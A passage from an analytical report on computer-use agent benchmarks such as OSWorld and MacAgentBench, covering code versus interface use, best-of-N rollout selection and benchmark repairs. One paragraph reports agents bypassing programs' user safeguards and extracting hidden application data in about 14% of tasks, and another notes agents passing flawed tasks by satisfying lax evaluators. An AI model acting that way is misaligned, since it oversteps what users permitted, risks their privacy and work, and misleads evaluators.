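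| Type of task | Programmer only | Operator only | Both | Gain over operator only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% | +21.3 |
| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% | +12.2 |
| Browser, mail and media | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% | +7.7 |
| VS Code and GIMP | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% | +2.4 |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% | −4.2 |
| All | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% | +10.1 |

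Adding the programmer raised the score by 10.1 points, too much to be due to chance. Office tasks gained the most. Each method alone solved less than 45% of them, but together they solved 64.8%, so the programmer and the operator must often have failed on different tasks. The loss on operating-system tasks was one task out of 24.

The programmer-only score of 35.7% fits Epoch AI's estimates. It is well above the 15% of tasks that need only a terminal and below the 45% that can be done largely or entirely with code.

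However, o3's planning presumably contributed more to CoACT-1's success than code did. The operator's model scored about 31% on OSWorld by itself but 50.7% inside the system without the programmer, where o3 still planned the work. That gain of almost 20 points is twice what code added. Replacing o3 with o4-mini as the orchestrator, while keeping the programmer and the operator, cut the full system's score from 60.8% to 43.4%.

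Code also saved fewer steps than the spreadsheet example suggests. The average fell from 11.2 steps with the operator alone to 10.2 with both, though the full system also completed tasks that the operator could not.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without Pointer

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own, without coding actions, and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, which can run code.

The 9.4-point difference is close to CoACT-1's gain from code, but it is much weaker evidence that code helps. Pointer replaced all the software around the model, not just the set of actions, and Anthropic's revised software later brought the model within 3 points of Pointer's score. Code may account for none of the 9.4 points, most of them, or any share in between.

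### MacAgentBench and prepared recipes

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' use of code on macOS. It has 676 tasks in 25 applications, made by writing four variants of each of 169 original tasks. Nearly 60% of the tasks can involve both the graphical interface and typed commands. Agents may use any method, and scripts check the result.

Fu and colleagues ran the same models in three setups with a limit of 50 steps. The baseline has only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Agent S3 can also run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the Mac itself, adds web search, memory and a library of "skills", which are prepared instructions for doing a job with a particular command-line tool, such as creating an Apple Note without opening the Notes app.

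| Model | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 34.5 points from OpenClaw and needed 8.6 steps per task instead of 27.1. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points. It may already have been typing commands into a terminal in the baseline setup, which lets a model send several lines of Python at once and gives it the Mac's password. Claude's baseline score may also be unusually low, because Fu and colleagues gave all three commercial models the same generic mouse-control prompt, while Anthropic's own OSWorld scores come from tools it built for Claude.

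Fu and colleagues split the tasks by whether a skill covers them to find out how much the recipes mattered. The next table shows OpenClaw's lead over the baseline, in points, for each group.

| Model | Tasks with a skill | Tasks without a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +33.5 | +29.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +30.1 | +29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +36.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +22.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +24.2 | −2.5 |
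| GPT-5.4 | +10.4 | −11.9 |

Without a recipe, OpenClaw did worse than the baseline for five of the eight models tested. Two of the five were small InternVL models that could not produce commands in OpenClaw's format and scored zero throughout. Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its skill library.

That conclusion doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept nearly all of their lead over the baseline. With Claude, OpenClaw lost its lead only over Agent S3, which can run code but has no skills. It was 5.1 points ahead of Agent S3 on tasks with a skill and 3.1 points behind on the rest. The strongest models seem able to work out the commands themselves, while weaker ones need instructions.

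The choice of tasks also favours OpenClaw. Fifteen of the 25 applications match one of its skills by name, and several are command-line tools that few Mac owners would know, such as SongSee, which draws pictures of sound files. A benchmark built around Photoshop or a company's payroll program would probably show a smaller advantage.

### Solution styles on longer tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports how models divide their effort on 108 long tasks when they are free to choose their methods. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget on code, file operations or application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of commands that programs accept directly from other programs. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% on such work and about 37% on the graphical interface. These figures come from one run per model, so they show how the two models worked but not which approach works better.

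The results are mixed. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed more tasks. MiniMax M3, which switched between styles most often, scored zero on 45%.

Each style led to an error on one purchase-order task. GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one of the approvals. In another task, which required a particular animated transition between slides, GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered images instead. The result could look similar on screen, but the file would contain no transition for a colleague to edit.

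Agents can also use code to bypass a program's safeguards for users. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, usually after hitting an obstacle. In about 14%, they extracted hidden application data, for example by reading a website's internal state with browser commands. XLANG Lab and its collaborators treat this as a safety problem because it can risk a user's privacy and ongoing work.

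### Web agents that use APIs

Many business software websites have an API as well as web pages. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares three ways for an agent to use such a platform, with the same model and tasks. One agent clicks through the web pages. Another chooses from a fixed set of tools, such as "list records" or "create entry". The third has only a terminal and a file system, and writes its own code to call the API. According to *CUAWright* (2026), which builds on this work, the terminal agent can outperform both others.

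*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) found almost no difference in scores between graphical and text interfaces. It tested the same Gemini Flash model on tasks from four competitions, with the same software operations available either as buttons on a screen or as text commands. The scores were within four points of each other in every competition, and were higher with the graphical interface in two.

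The two studies' results probably differ because their API agents could do different things. In the competition tests, each text command did the same thing as a button, so the API offered no shortcut. An agent that writes its own code can update 200 records with one loop, while an agent using the web pages has to open them one by one or find a bulk-edit feature. If this explanation is right, much of the advantage of code comes from combining and repeating operations, not from avoiding the screen.

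### What a score with code measures

Some researchers regard code as a good way to use a computer. *CLI-Anything* proposes that agents should normally work through commands and keep the graphical interface as a fallback, and *CUAWright* describes an agent built on that principle. A user who wants blank cells in a spreadsheet filled doesn't care how the agent fills them, and commands are easier to repeat and check than a series of clicks. On this view, OSWorld is right to accept scripts, because its score measures whether an agent can get the job done on the computer.

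The opposing view is that scripts make the score a poor measure of interface skill. Epoch AI warns that a higher OSWorld score may reflect better use of the terminal or Python rather than of the graphical interface. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between APIs, which give precise commands, and graphical interfaces, which extend to old and proprietary software that has no API. Someone who wants to automate such software needs to know whether an agent can operate it through the screen.

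Answering this question properly requires a test that rules out code. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes such a test, in which agents may only click, drag, scroll, type and use keyboard shortcuts, and must make every change through the visible program. The prompt forbids scripts, shell commands and direct edits to files. An agent could still break these rules, so removing the terminal from the machine would be safer.

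OSWorld scores can still give a rough lower limit on interface skill. Suppose an agent passed every one of the 45% of tasks where code can do much of the work. If its overall success rate is $s$, its success rate on the remaining tasks is

$$\frac{s - 0.45}{0.55}$$

If we assume an agent completed every scriptable task, we can calculate the minimum success rate it must have had on the others. This minimum is only 29% for CoACT-1, which scored 60.8% overall, but 75% for Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, and 82% for the leading framework, which scored 90.2%. Newer models may have found scripts for tasks that Epoch AI's reviewers thought needed the interface, which would make these minimums too high. But unless they found a great many, the best agents of 2026 must also be good at using the interface. GPT-4's 12.24% in 2024 was lower than the share of tasks that need only a terminal, so that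 score alone doesn't show that it could use the interface.

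## Running many attempts and selecting one

The same agent can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next, so developers can run several complete attempts, or rollouts, and submit the one that a judge model selects. Using this method, called best-of-N, Agent S3 scored 72.6% in December 2025, the first verified OSWorld score above the human figure.

### What ten rollouts can add

Let $p_i$ be an agent's chance of completing task $i$ in any one rollout. If the rollouts are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. On average, the share of $n$ tasks that the agent completes at least once is therefore

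$$C_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^N\right)$$

This is also the score of a perfect selector, which submits a successful rollout whenever there is one.

Suppose an agent always completes half of the tasks, completes another quarter half the time, and never completes the rest. One rollout scores 62.5% on average. With a perfect selector, two rollouts score 68.8%, four score 73.4% and ten score about 75%. More rollouts add almost nothing after that, because the agent can't do the last quarter of the tasks.

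An agent with a 62.5% chance of completing each task would get the same score from one rollout, but in ten rollouts it would complete almost every task at least once. The possible gain therefore depends on how inconsistent the agent is. The selector determines how much of that gain the agent gets, and one that picks at random scores 62.5% regardless of the number of rollouts.

### How Behavior Judge selects a rollout

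Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built Agent S3's selector, Behavior Judge. They first named it Behavior Best-of-N, which is why the leaderboard labels its entries "bBoN".

The agent first attempts the task several times, each from the same starting state. The attempts differ because the model's choices are partly random, and developers can add variety by using more than one model.

A vision-language model then writes a short account of each rollout. For every action, it receives the action and screenshots taken before it and three seconds after it, and describes what changed. For clicks and drags, the software marks the pointer's position on the earlier screenshot and enlarges the area around it on the later one. This helps the model detect, for example, that a click on Save did nothing even though the agent treated it as successful. The account consists of these descriptions plus the rollout's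 first and last screenshots.

Finally, a judge model receives all the accounts together as a multiple-choice question and picks one. It is prompted to cite and contrast what happened in each rollout. The judge has no access to the evaluator's verdict, and the reported score counts only the rollout it picked.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried a tournament in which the judge compared two rollouts at a time. For ten rollouts, the tournament takes nine judge calls instead of one, and the judge reads 18 accounts instead of ten. In tests with two to five rollouts, comparing all the rollouts at once scored 1 to 4 points higher than the tournament.

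Parts of the judge's prompt suit OSWorld especially well. Under the prompt, the judge should prefer rollouts that keep a spreadsheet's layout and formatting, or that close Chrome's settings tab. If no rollout satisfies the request, the judge should choose one that declared the task impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of OSWorld's tasks. Most users would want an agent to follow similar rules, but they also help the judge predict what the evaluators accept.

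### OSWorld results with ten rollouts

The table compares the average score of a single rollout with the score after selection. In the last row, the single-rollout score is the average of the two models' scores, 62.6% and 66.0%.

| Rollouts | Single rollout | After selection | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten by GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 |
| Ten by GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% | 10.4 |
| Ten by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, judged by the same model | 33.3% | 40.9% | 7.6 |
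| Ten by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, judged by GPT-5 | 33.3% | 51.5% | 18.2 |
| Five by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 8.3 |

The two Qwen rows use the same ten rollouts, so the 10.6-point difference between them comes entirely from the selector. GPT-5 also judged GPT-5 Mini's rollouts, so part of a weaker agent's gain comes from a stronger model's ability to recognise good rollouts. A developer with only the weaker model would gain less.

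Adding Opus 4.5 raised the selected score by 2.7 points over GPT-5 alone. The average single rollout also scored 1.7 points higher in the mixed set, so better rollouts may explain most of the gain, with variety adding only a little.

Selection raised scores less with 50 steps than with 100. At 50 steps, GPT-5 Mini gained 7.8 points and GPT-5 gained only 2.4, from 61.1% to 63.5%. Each selected score comes from one pass over the tasks, so chance could explain part of the difference.

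Comparing the rollouts with each other matters a great deal. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted WebJudge, the evaluator from the Online-Mind2Web study, to rate each rollout separately from 1 to 5. They submitted the highest-rated rollout and broke ties at random. On GPT-5 Mini's ten rollouts, this method scored only 50.4%, about two tasks better than picking at random. A five-point scale probably produces many ties, and a judge that sees one rollout at a time can't detect when it lacks a step that another rollout included.

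The written accounts contributed less. GPT-5 Mini scored 60.2% when the judge compared its rollouts using the full accounts, 56.8% with a separate caption for each screenshot, and 56.0% with screenshots alone. The screenshot-only version was at a disadvantage, however, because the judge could hold only 50 screenshots in memory in total, or five per rollout.

Selection also helped on other operating systems. Choosing among three GPT-5 rollouts per task raised the success rate by 6.4 points on Windows Agent Arena (about ten tasks) and 3.5 points on AndroidWorld (about four tasks). Windows Agent Arena shares several programs with OSWorld, including LibreOffice, Chrome and VS Code, so it only partly tests whether the method works on unfamiliar software.

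### How often the judge picks correctly

The judge's choice affects the score only on mixed tasks, where some rollouts succeeded and others failed. If $A$ is the share of tasks on which every rollout succeeded, $M$ the share of mixed tasks and $q$ the judge's accuracy on them, the selected score is

$$S = A + Mq$$

With ten GPT-5 rollouts per task, 159 of the 361 tasks (44.0%) had both successful and failed rollouts. Behavior Judge picked a successful rollout on 78.4% of these mixed tasks, and its overall success rate was 69.9%. These figures imply that all ten rollouts succeeded on about 35.4% of tasks, so a perfect selector would have scored about 79%. Behavior Judge therefore gained 7.3 points over a single rollout, out of a possible 17 or so.

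An accuracy of 78.4% is also only about 16 points better than random selection. Given the single-rollout average of 62.6%, a random pick would have been right on about 62% of the mixed tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that the judge is more accurate than this, because OSWorld's scripts sometimes reject valid solutions. They inspected the 35 mixed tasks on which the script had rejected the judge's choice and concluded that the judge was wrong on only 12. With that correction, the judge's accuracy rises to 92.8% and the overall score to 76.3%. But they checked only the apparent failures. Scripts can also pass incorrect solutions, so reviewing the apparent successes could have lowered the score.

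In eight of the 12 remaining errors, the written account was wrong. In one, a user wanted more vibrant colours in a photo, but the agent set the vibrancy to −17.0. The model missed the minus sign, so the account described an increase.

The other four errors involved code. In one task, the agent had to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", and it began with a script in both rollouts shown. In the first rollout, it checked the result and stopped. In the second, it wrongly decided that the script had failed and started again by hand. The judge chose the second rollout, apparently because many visible steps give a fuller account than one script does.

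The next table gives results for four rollouts per task, split evenly between the models listed. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would get.

| Models | Selected by the judge | Completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 78.0% |
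| All four | 65.9% | 75.4% |

Gemini completed tasks that GPT-5 could not, so replacing two GPT-5 rollouts with two from Gemini raised the score that a perfect selector would get by 3.3 points. The score from the judge's actual selections rose by only 0.2 points, less than one task.

With a perfect selector, GPT-5's score rose from 74.7% with four rollouts to about 79% with ten, so GPT-5 must have a low success rate on some tasks. Those tasks are likely to be the hardest to judge, because the judge has to find one good rollout among many plausible failures.

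*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) also shows how much selection depends on the judge. It tested selection on stored rollouts from 14 agent tasks, which were not specifically about graphical interfaces. The success rate was 22.9% with one rollout and 45.5% when the best judge chose among ten. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, ten rollouts did slightly worse than one. Majority voting among judges did best with five rollouts and got worse with more. Extra rollouts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but they can also add failures that a judge mistakes for successes.

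Small visual details are a particular problem on desktops. For example, it is easy to miss in a screenshot that an agent has typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 attempts, while a script that read the application's data agreed on 113. A selector that could inspect the saved files might therefore recover more of the possible gain, but someone would have to write the checks for each new task.

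### Tasks solved at least once

Andreux and colleagues report that Surfer 2 scored 60.1% on OSWorld with one attempt, 72.0% with five and 77.0% with ten. The five- and ten-attempt scores, called pass@5 and pass@10, are perfect-selector scores, like Surfer 2's ten-attempt score on WebArena.

The table puts both agents' OSWorld results on the same footing.

| Agent | Attempts | One attempt | Selected by a judge | Solved at least once |
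|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% | About 79% |
| Surfer 2 | 5 | 60.1% | Not tested | 72.0% |
| Surfer 2 | 10 | 60.1% | Not tested | 77.0% |

Andreux and colleagues say that Surfer 2 exceeds human performance on OSWorld with multiple attempts. By the same measure, Agent S3 exceeded the human figure with four GPT-5 rollouts, but its success rate was at most 69.9% when a judge selected one of ten rollouts. If a judge recovered the same share of the possible gain from Surfer 2's ten attempts as Agent S3's judge did, about 43%, Surfer 2's success rate would be roughly 67%.

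The same caution applies to Surfer 2's 93.1% on AndroidWorld, which counts tasks solved in any of three attempts. However, the agent already scored higher than people on that benchmark when it had only one attempt per task.

Pass@N is still useful to developers. Andreux and colleagues treat it as a measure of which tasks the agent can do, rather than how reliably it does them, and suggest training on the successful attempts. Pass@N also shows how much a better judge could raise the success rate.

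### Whether 72.6% beats people

Agent S3's 72.6% avoids the problem with Surfer 2's score because the judge chose one rollout per task without knowing which had succeeded, as it could for a real user. The claim that Agent S3 surpasses human performance has other weaknesses.

The margin is one of them, because a lead of 0.24 points amounts to less than one task. The score also comes from a single run of the whole procedure. Even if 72.6% is the system's true average, a repeat would score below the human figure about four times in ten, assuming selected scores vary between runs about as much as Agent S3's single-rollout scores do in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The human figure, which comes from students, is uncertain too, and was measured on an older version of the tasks.

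Agent S3 also had ten attempts at each task, while the students had one. With one attempt, it scored 6 to 10 points below them, depending on the model.

Nobody has tested how well people would do under the agent's rules, with ten students attempting each task and a judge choosing among their results. If a random student had a 72.36% chance of completing each task, two students who each tried every task would together complete 92% of them. If all the students' failures came from tasks that nobody could complete, extra attempts would add nothing. The real gain is probably in between, since people often fail through carelessness, as the students tested on WebArena did.

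The comparison is a reasonable way to judge two services, but it does not show that the agent uses a computer as reliably as a person does. A user receives one result and may not care how many attempts it took, and running ten copies of an agent is much easier than hiring ten people. One can therefore argue that the score should reflect the agent's ability to make repeated attempts.

These results support the claim that Agent S3 with ten rollouts did about as well as the students on OSWorld, but they don't show that it did better.

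The claim mattered much less within eleven weeks, when another framework passed the human figure with one attempt per task. Every verified entry above that figure since then has also used one attempt. Repeated attempts added about 8 points to Agent S3's score but, as far as the leaderboard shows, they account for none of the rise from 72.6% to 90.2%.

### The cost of ten attempts, and tasks that can't be repeated

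Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that running several attempts and selecting one makes unreliable agents more robust without training a new model, because different attempts often succeed on different tasks. The attempts can run at the same time on copies of a virtual machine, so the wait is close to that of a single attempt.

However, the computing cost of a task with ten rollouts is about 12 times that of a single attempt, because the accounts and the judging add about a fifth to the cost of the rollouts. Running all ten rollouts of the 361 tasks took 15 hours and 54 minutes on four large cloud machines. Writing the accounts took another 1 hour and 19 minutes, and the judging took 20 minutes. Even when the rollouts run in parallel, judging can't start until the slowest one finishes.

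Using a cheaper model for some or all of the rollouts can reduce the cost, but it lowers the score. Four rollouts by GPT-5 scored 66.5%, two by GPT-5 and two by GPT-5 Mini scored 64.9%, and four by GPT-5 Mini scored 57.0%.

The larger obstacle is that every attempt must start from the same state. OSWorld resets its virtual machine before each attempt, but people's own computers usually have no such reset, and several agents working on one desktop at once would interfere with each other. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave real desktops to future work.

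Separate virtual machines don't solve the problem when the task affects something outside them. Ten copies of an agent logged in to the same Amazon account would share one shopping cart. If the task is to send an email, ten successful rollouts could send it ten times, and selecting the best one afterwards would not undo the other nine. OSWorld has few such tasks, and Agent S3's test left out the eight that need a Google Drive account.

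The method suits work on files that a developer can copy, such as editing a spreadsheet or a photo. It suits purchases, messages and shared records much less well, unless the agent can do everything up to the final step in isolation and wait for the judge to choose an attempt before completing it.

### Choosing among actions instead of rollouts

GTA1 selects among possible actions at each step, which avoids the need for resets. The planning model proposes several next actions from the same screenshot. A judge, which can be the planning model itself, picks one, and the agent carries out only that action. Yan Yang and colleagues, who built GTA1, chose this design because many actions on a computer are irreversible, which makes it impractical to try out whole sequences in advance.

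On the original OSWorld tasks, with o3 as both planner and judge, choosing among eight proposals made only a small difference.

| Step budget | One proposal per step | Eight proposals per step | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.3% | 43.4% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 43.4% | 45.2% | 1.8 |

Each gain is about seven or eight tasks out of 369, small enough to be due to chance. The method also helped UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model from ByteDance, which scored higher with 15 steps and 32 proposals per step than with 100 steps and no selection. Using fewer steps saves waiting time, because the model can generate the proposals simultaneously. But the 100-step score was not hard to beat, since on the corrected tasks this model scores only 2.9 points higher with 100 steps than with 15.

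Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that when selection happens one action at a time, the agent remains committed to its current plan, so it may pick the best next click on a difficult route and never discover an easier one. Selecting among whole rollouts avoids this problem. It also lets Behavior Judge evaluate the observed effects of actions, which a step-by-step judge has to predict. That may explain why Agent S3 gained 7.3 points from selection and GTA1 only about 2, but the two tests used different models, software and numbers of candidates.

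## How corrections to the benchmarks changed the scores

An agent's score can also rise because the test has changed. XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld in July 2025 and has kept editing it since. Other teams have repaired WebArena, and developers have shortened or rewritten the WebVoyager task list.

### What OSWorld-Verified changed

The OSWorld team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, companies and labs that used it still reported about 300 problems, and about ten people spent two months fixing them, according to XLANG Lab.

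Some tasks broke because websites changed. One required exporting results from speedtest.net as a CSV file (a plain-text table), an option the site later removed. Other sites began to block automated visitors or require proof that a visitor was human.

Some instructions were ambiguous. In GIMP, for example, resizing an image differs from resizing one of its layers, and some tasks did not make clear which the user wanted.

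Some evaluators were too strict. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The result is correct whether or not the agent also double-spaces the empty line, but the evaluator did not accept both versions.

Other tasks failed during setup. In one, the user wants a screenshot copied to the cursor's position in a document. The setup script presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice Writer has not finished loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and even a perfect agent puts the screenshot in the wrong place. XLANG Lab changed the script to wait until the document is open.

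The lab says it mainly changed the evaluators, and edited instructions only when necessary, to keep scores as comparable as possible. However, Epoch AI reports that the July release updated most of the instructions as well as the evaluators. Both accounts could be true if many of the edits were small. The difference matters because a new instruction can change what the agent does, unlike a new evaluator, which affects only the score.

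Some of the changes raise scores even if agents fully complete no additional tasks. A function that compares Word documents used to return 0 or 1 and can now return a fraction. A function that checks e-books used to multiply the marks for different parts and now averages them, so a book with marks of 1, 1 and 0 would have scored 0 before and would score 0.67 now.

The sources of XLANG Lab's feedback may also have favoured higher scores. Much of the feedback came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Simular. A developer has much more reason to report an evaluator that rejects its agent's correct work than one that accepts a wrong result.

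### Errors that remained

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld as it stood after the July corrections. It found that XLANG Lab had since changed about 10% of the instructions again, about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, and about 10% depended on live websites. Each group contains roughly 36 tasks, and the groups may overlap.

Some of the serious errors cause correct work to be rejected, and others cause poor work to be accepted. In one task, the agent has to calculate a price from a table, and the reference answer is 24.93, while Epoch AI's calculation gives 25.27. In another, the agent has to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the evaluator also requires pickup and return at noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. But when a user asks to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, the evaluator accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%.

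Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the evaluator. One refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI could not identify. In another, a user asks for advice about a browser that keeps opening an unwanted page, but the agent has to change the settings to pass.

The tasks that depend on live websites can become easier or harder without anyone editing them. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend, and the evaluator looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, every agent fails the task. If five such tasks broke between two runs, the later agent could lose up to 1.4 points.

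The edits since July 2025 could have raised scores too, but they can't explain most of the later progress. The best verified single-model score rose by 42.1 points, from 43.9% in July 2025 to 86.0% in August 2026. If all the tasks with new instructions had been impossible before, and Claude Fable 5 now passed 86% of them, the edits would account for 8.6 of those points and leave 33.5. The real contribution is probably much smaller, because many of those tasks must have been possible already. This estimate covers only the edits that Epoch AI counted, and XLANG Lab may have made others since.

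### Scores before and after July 2025

Several agents have scores on both the original and corrected versions of OSWorld with the same step budget. The original scores below come from papers by agent developers, and the corrected scores come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard.

| Agent | Steps | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 15.5% | 27.1% | +11.6 |
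| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 26.0% | 35.8% | +9.8 |
| GTA1 with o3 | 50 | 43.4% | 48.6% | +5.2 |
| GTA1 with o3 | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-4o | 15 | 22.7% | 26.8% | +4.1 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% | −1.3 |

Scores from two single runs can differ by about 4 points by chance, so the gains for Agent S2 and Jedi are uncertain. Claude's gains are too large to be explained by chance, but the corrections may not be the only cause, because XLANG Lab also wrote new software to run the model. GTA1's verified entry could run code, which the earlier version may not have been able to do.

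With 50 steps in both tests, OpenAI's model hardly changed, so the corrections probably explain little of its 6.8-point drop from its launch score.

The corrections to OSWorld raised some scores and lowered others. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's model at 38.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 28.0% on the original tasks. On the corrected tasks, Claude leads with 35.8% to OpenAI's 31.3%. No single correction factor could reverse the order, so there is no reliable way to convert an old OSWorld score into a new one.

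Nobody seems to have published a controlled test, which would run the same agent several times on both the original and corrected tasks with the same software, machines and step budget. The closest comparison uses two versions of AutoGLM-OS, Lai and colleagues' agent. The version that reads text scored 48.1% on the original tasks and 47.3% on the corrected ones, and the version that uses screenshots scored 48.9% and 48.0%.

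Both changes are too small to mean much, because scores vary between runs of the same model. The 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA scored 46.1%, 43.9% and 45.1% in three runs on the same tasks with the same budget, according to *OpenCUA* (2025). AutoGLM-OS may also have had little to gain from more lenient checks. Its developers trained it on tasks with automatic checks similar to OSWorld's, so it could already have learned to produce the results that strict checks accept.

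The July corrections therefore seem to have added between zero and about 10 points, depending on the agent. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11.6-point increase is less than a sixth of the 74-point rise from GPT-4's 12.24% to Claude Fable 5's 86.0%. The corrections matter much more when comparing agents from the first and second halves of 2025. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9% in July is 5.8 points above OpenAI's launch score from January, but the two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark, so the difference may not reflect a real gain.

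### How much a repair can add

Suppose that a share $f$ of the tasks is impossible to pass and that an agent passes a share $v$ of the others. If the maintainers repair the impossible tasks and they turn out to be as hard as the rest, the score changes as follows:

$$S_{\text{before}} = (1-f)\,v \qquad S_{\text{after}} = v \qquad S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}} = f\,v$$

When 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent that solves 60% of the valid tasks scores 54% before the repair and 60% after it, a gain of 6 points. An agent that solves 80% of the valid tasks goes from 72% to 80%, a gain of 8 points. GPT-4's score of 12.24% would rise to only 13.6%. Stronger agents gain more points from the same repair, so the gap between two agents widens even though neither has changed.

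Repairing lax evaluators lowers scores, especially those of weaker agents. If the evaluators for 5% of tasks accept any result and the maintainers fix them, an agent that solves 60% of the valid tasks loses 2 points and one that solves 20% loses 4. A release that repairs both lax and overly strict evaluators can therefore raise some scores and lower others. Agents also fail in different ways, so a strict evaluator might often affect one agent but never another.

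### The human figure after a repair

Correcting the tasks affects human scores in the same way, but XLANG Lab doesn't appear to have tested people on the corrected tasks. The project page by Xie and colleagues still gives the original human score of 72.36%, and newer papers such as *OS-Omni* cite it too.

As an illustration, suppose that 10% of the original tasks had serious flaws and that the students failed all of them. Their 72.36% would then be equivalent to

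$$\frac{72.36}{0.9} = 80.4\%$$

on a repaired test. Agent S3's 72.6% from December 2025 would be well below this adjusted figure. The first verified agent to match it would be Holo3-35B-A3B, with an average of 80.4% on 20 April 2026. The first to beat it would be Pointer Agent, which scored 81.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 on 21 May. The crossing would move from late 2025 to spring 2026.

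The best agents would still outscore the students, but by less. Claude Fable 5's lead would shrink from 13.6 points to 5.6, which is about twice the standard error of the difference and so borderline statistically significant. The leading framework, from Intelligence Indeed, would be ahead by 9.8 points, which is still clearly significant.

An adjustment of 8 points is probably too large. The students did the tasks before the benchmark's release, when many of the websites that later changed still worked as the tasks required. They may also have guessed what some ambiguous instructions meant, as agents sometimes do. If they passed half of the flawed tasks, they would have completed 74.8% of the sound ones.

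Even with that smaller adjustment, the HIPPO framework's 74.5% from February 2026 would fall just short of the human score, and the first verified score above it would be 78.3%, from the OpenAPA framework with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 April. Agents passed the human score in late 2025 only if the students' 2024 score is used without adjustment.

### What a score near 90% means

Intelligence Indeed's agent scored 90.2%, more than the 90% that a perfect agent could score if a tenth of the current tasks were still impossible. So either XLANG Lab has repaired some of the flawed tasks since Epoch AI's review, or agents can pass some of them despite the flaws.

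An agent can often pass a flawed task. It can satisfy a lax evaluator without doing the task well, or guess which meaning of an ambiguous instruction the evaluator accepts. It can also match a wrong reference answer because it made the same mistake as the person who wrote it, or because it saw the answer in training. If an agent reported 24.93 for the price calculation, for instance, it would be worth checking how it got that answer.

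If an agent passes a share $u$ of the flawed tenth, its success rate on the sound tasks is

$$v = \frac{S - 0.1u}{0.9}$$

The table gives this rate for the top verified framework and the top two single models.

| Agent | Reported score | Fails every flawed task | Passes half of them | Passes all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | About 100% | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
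| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 92.7% | 87.1% | 81.6% |

All three agents are clearly good at the sound tasks, but their ranking is less certain. The framework leads Claude Fable 5 by about 15 tasks, and about 36 tasks may be flawed, so the whole lead could come from tasks whose scores are a poor measure of skill. Recalculating the scores without the flawed tasks would settle the ranking, and would require only a list of those tasks and each agent's results on them.

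### Repairs to WebArena

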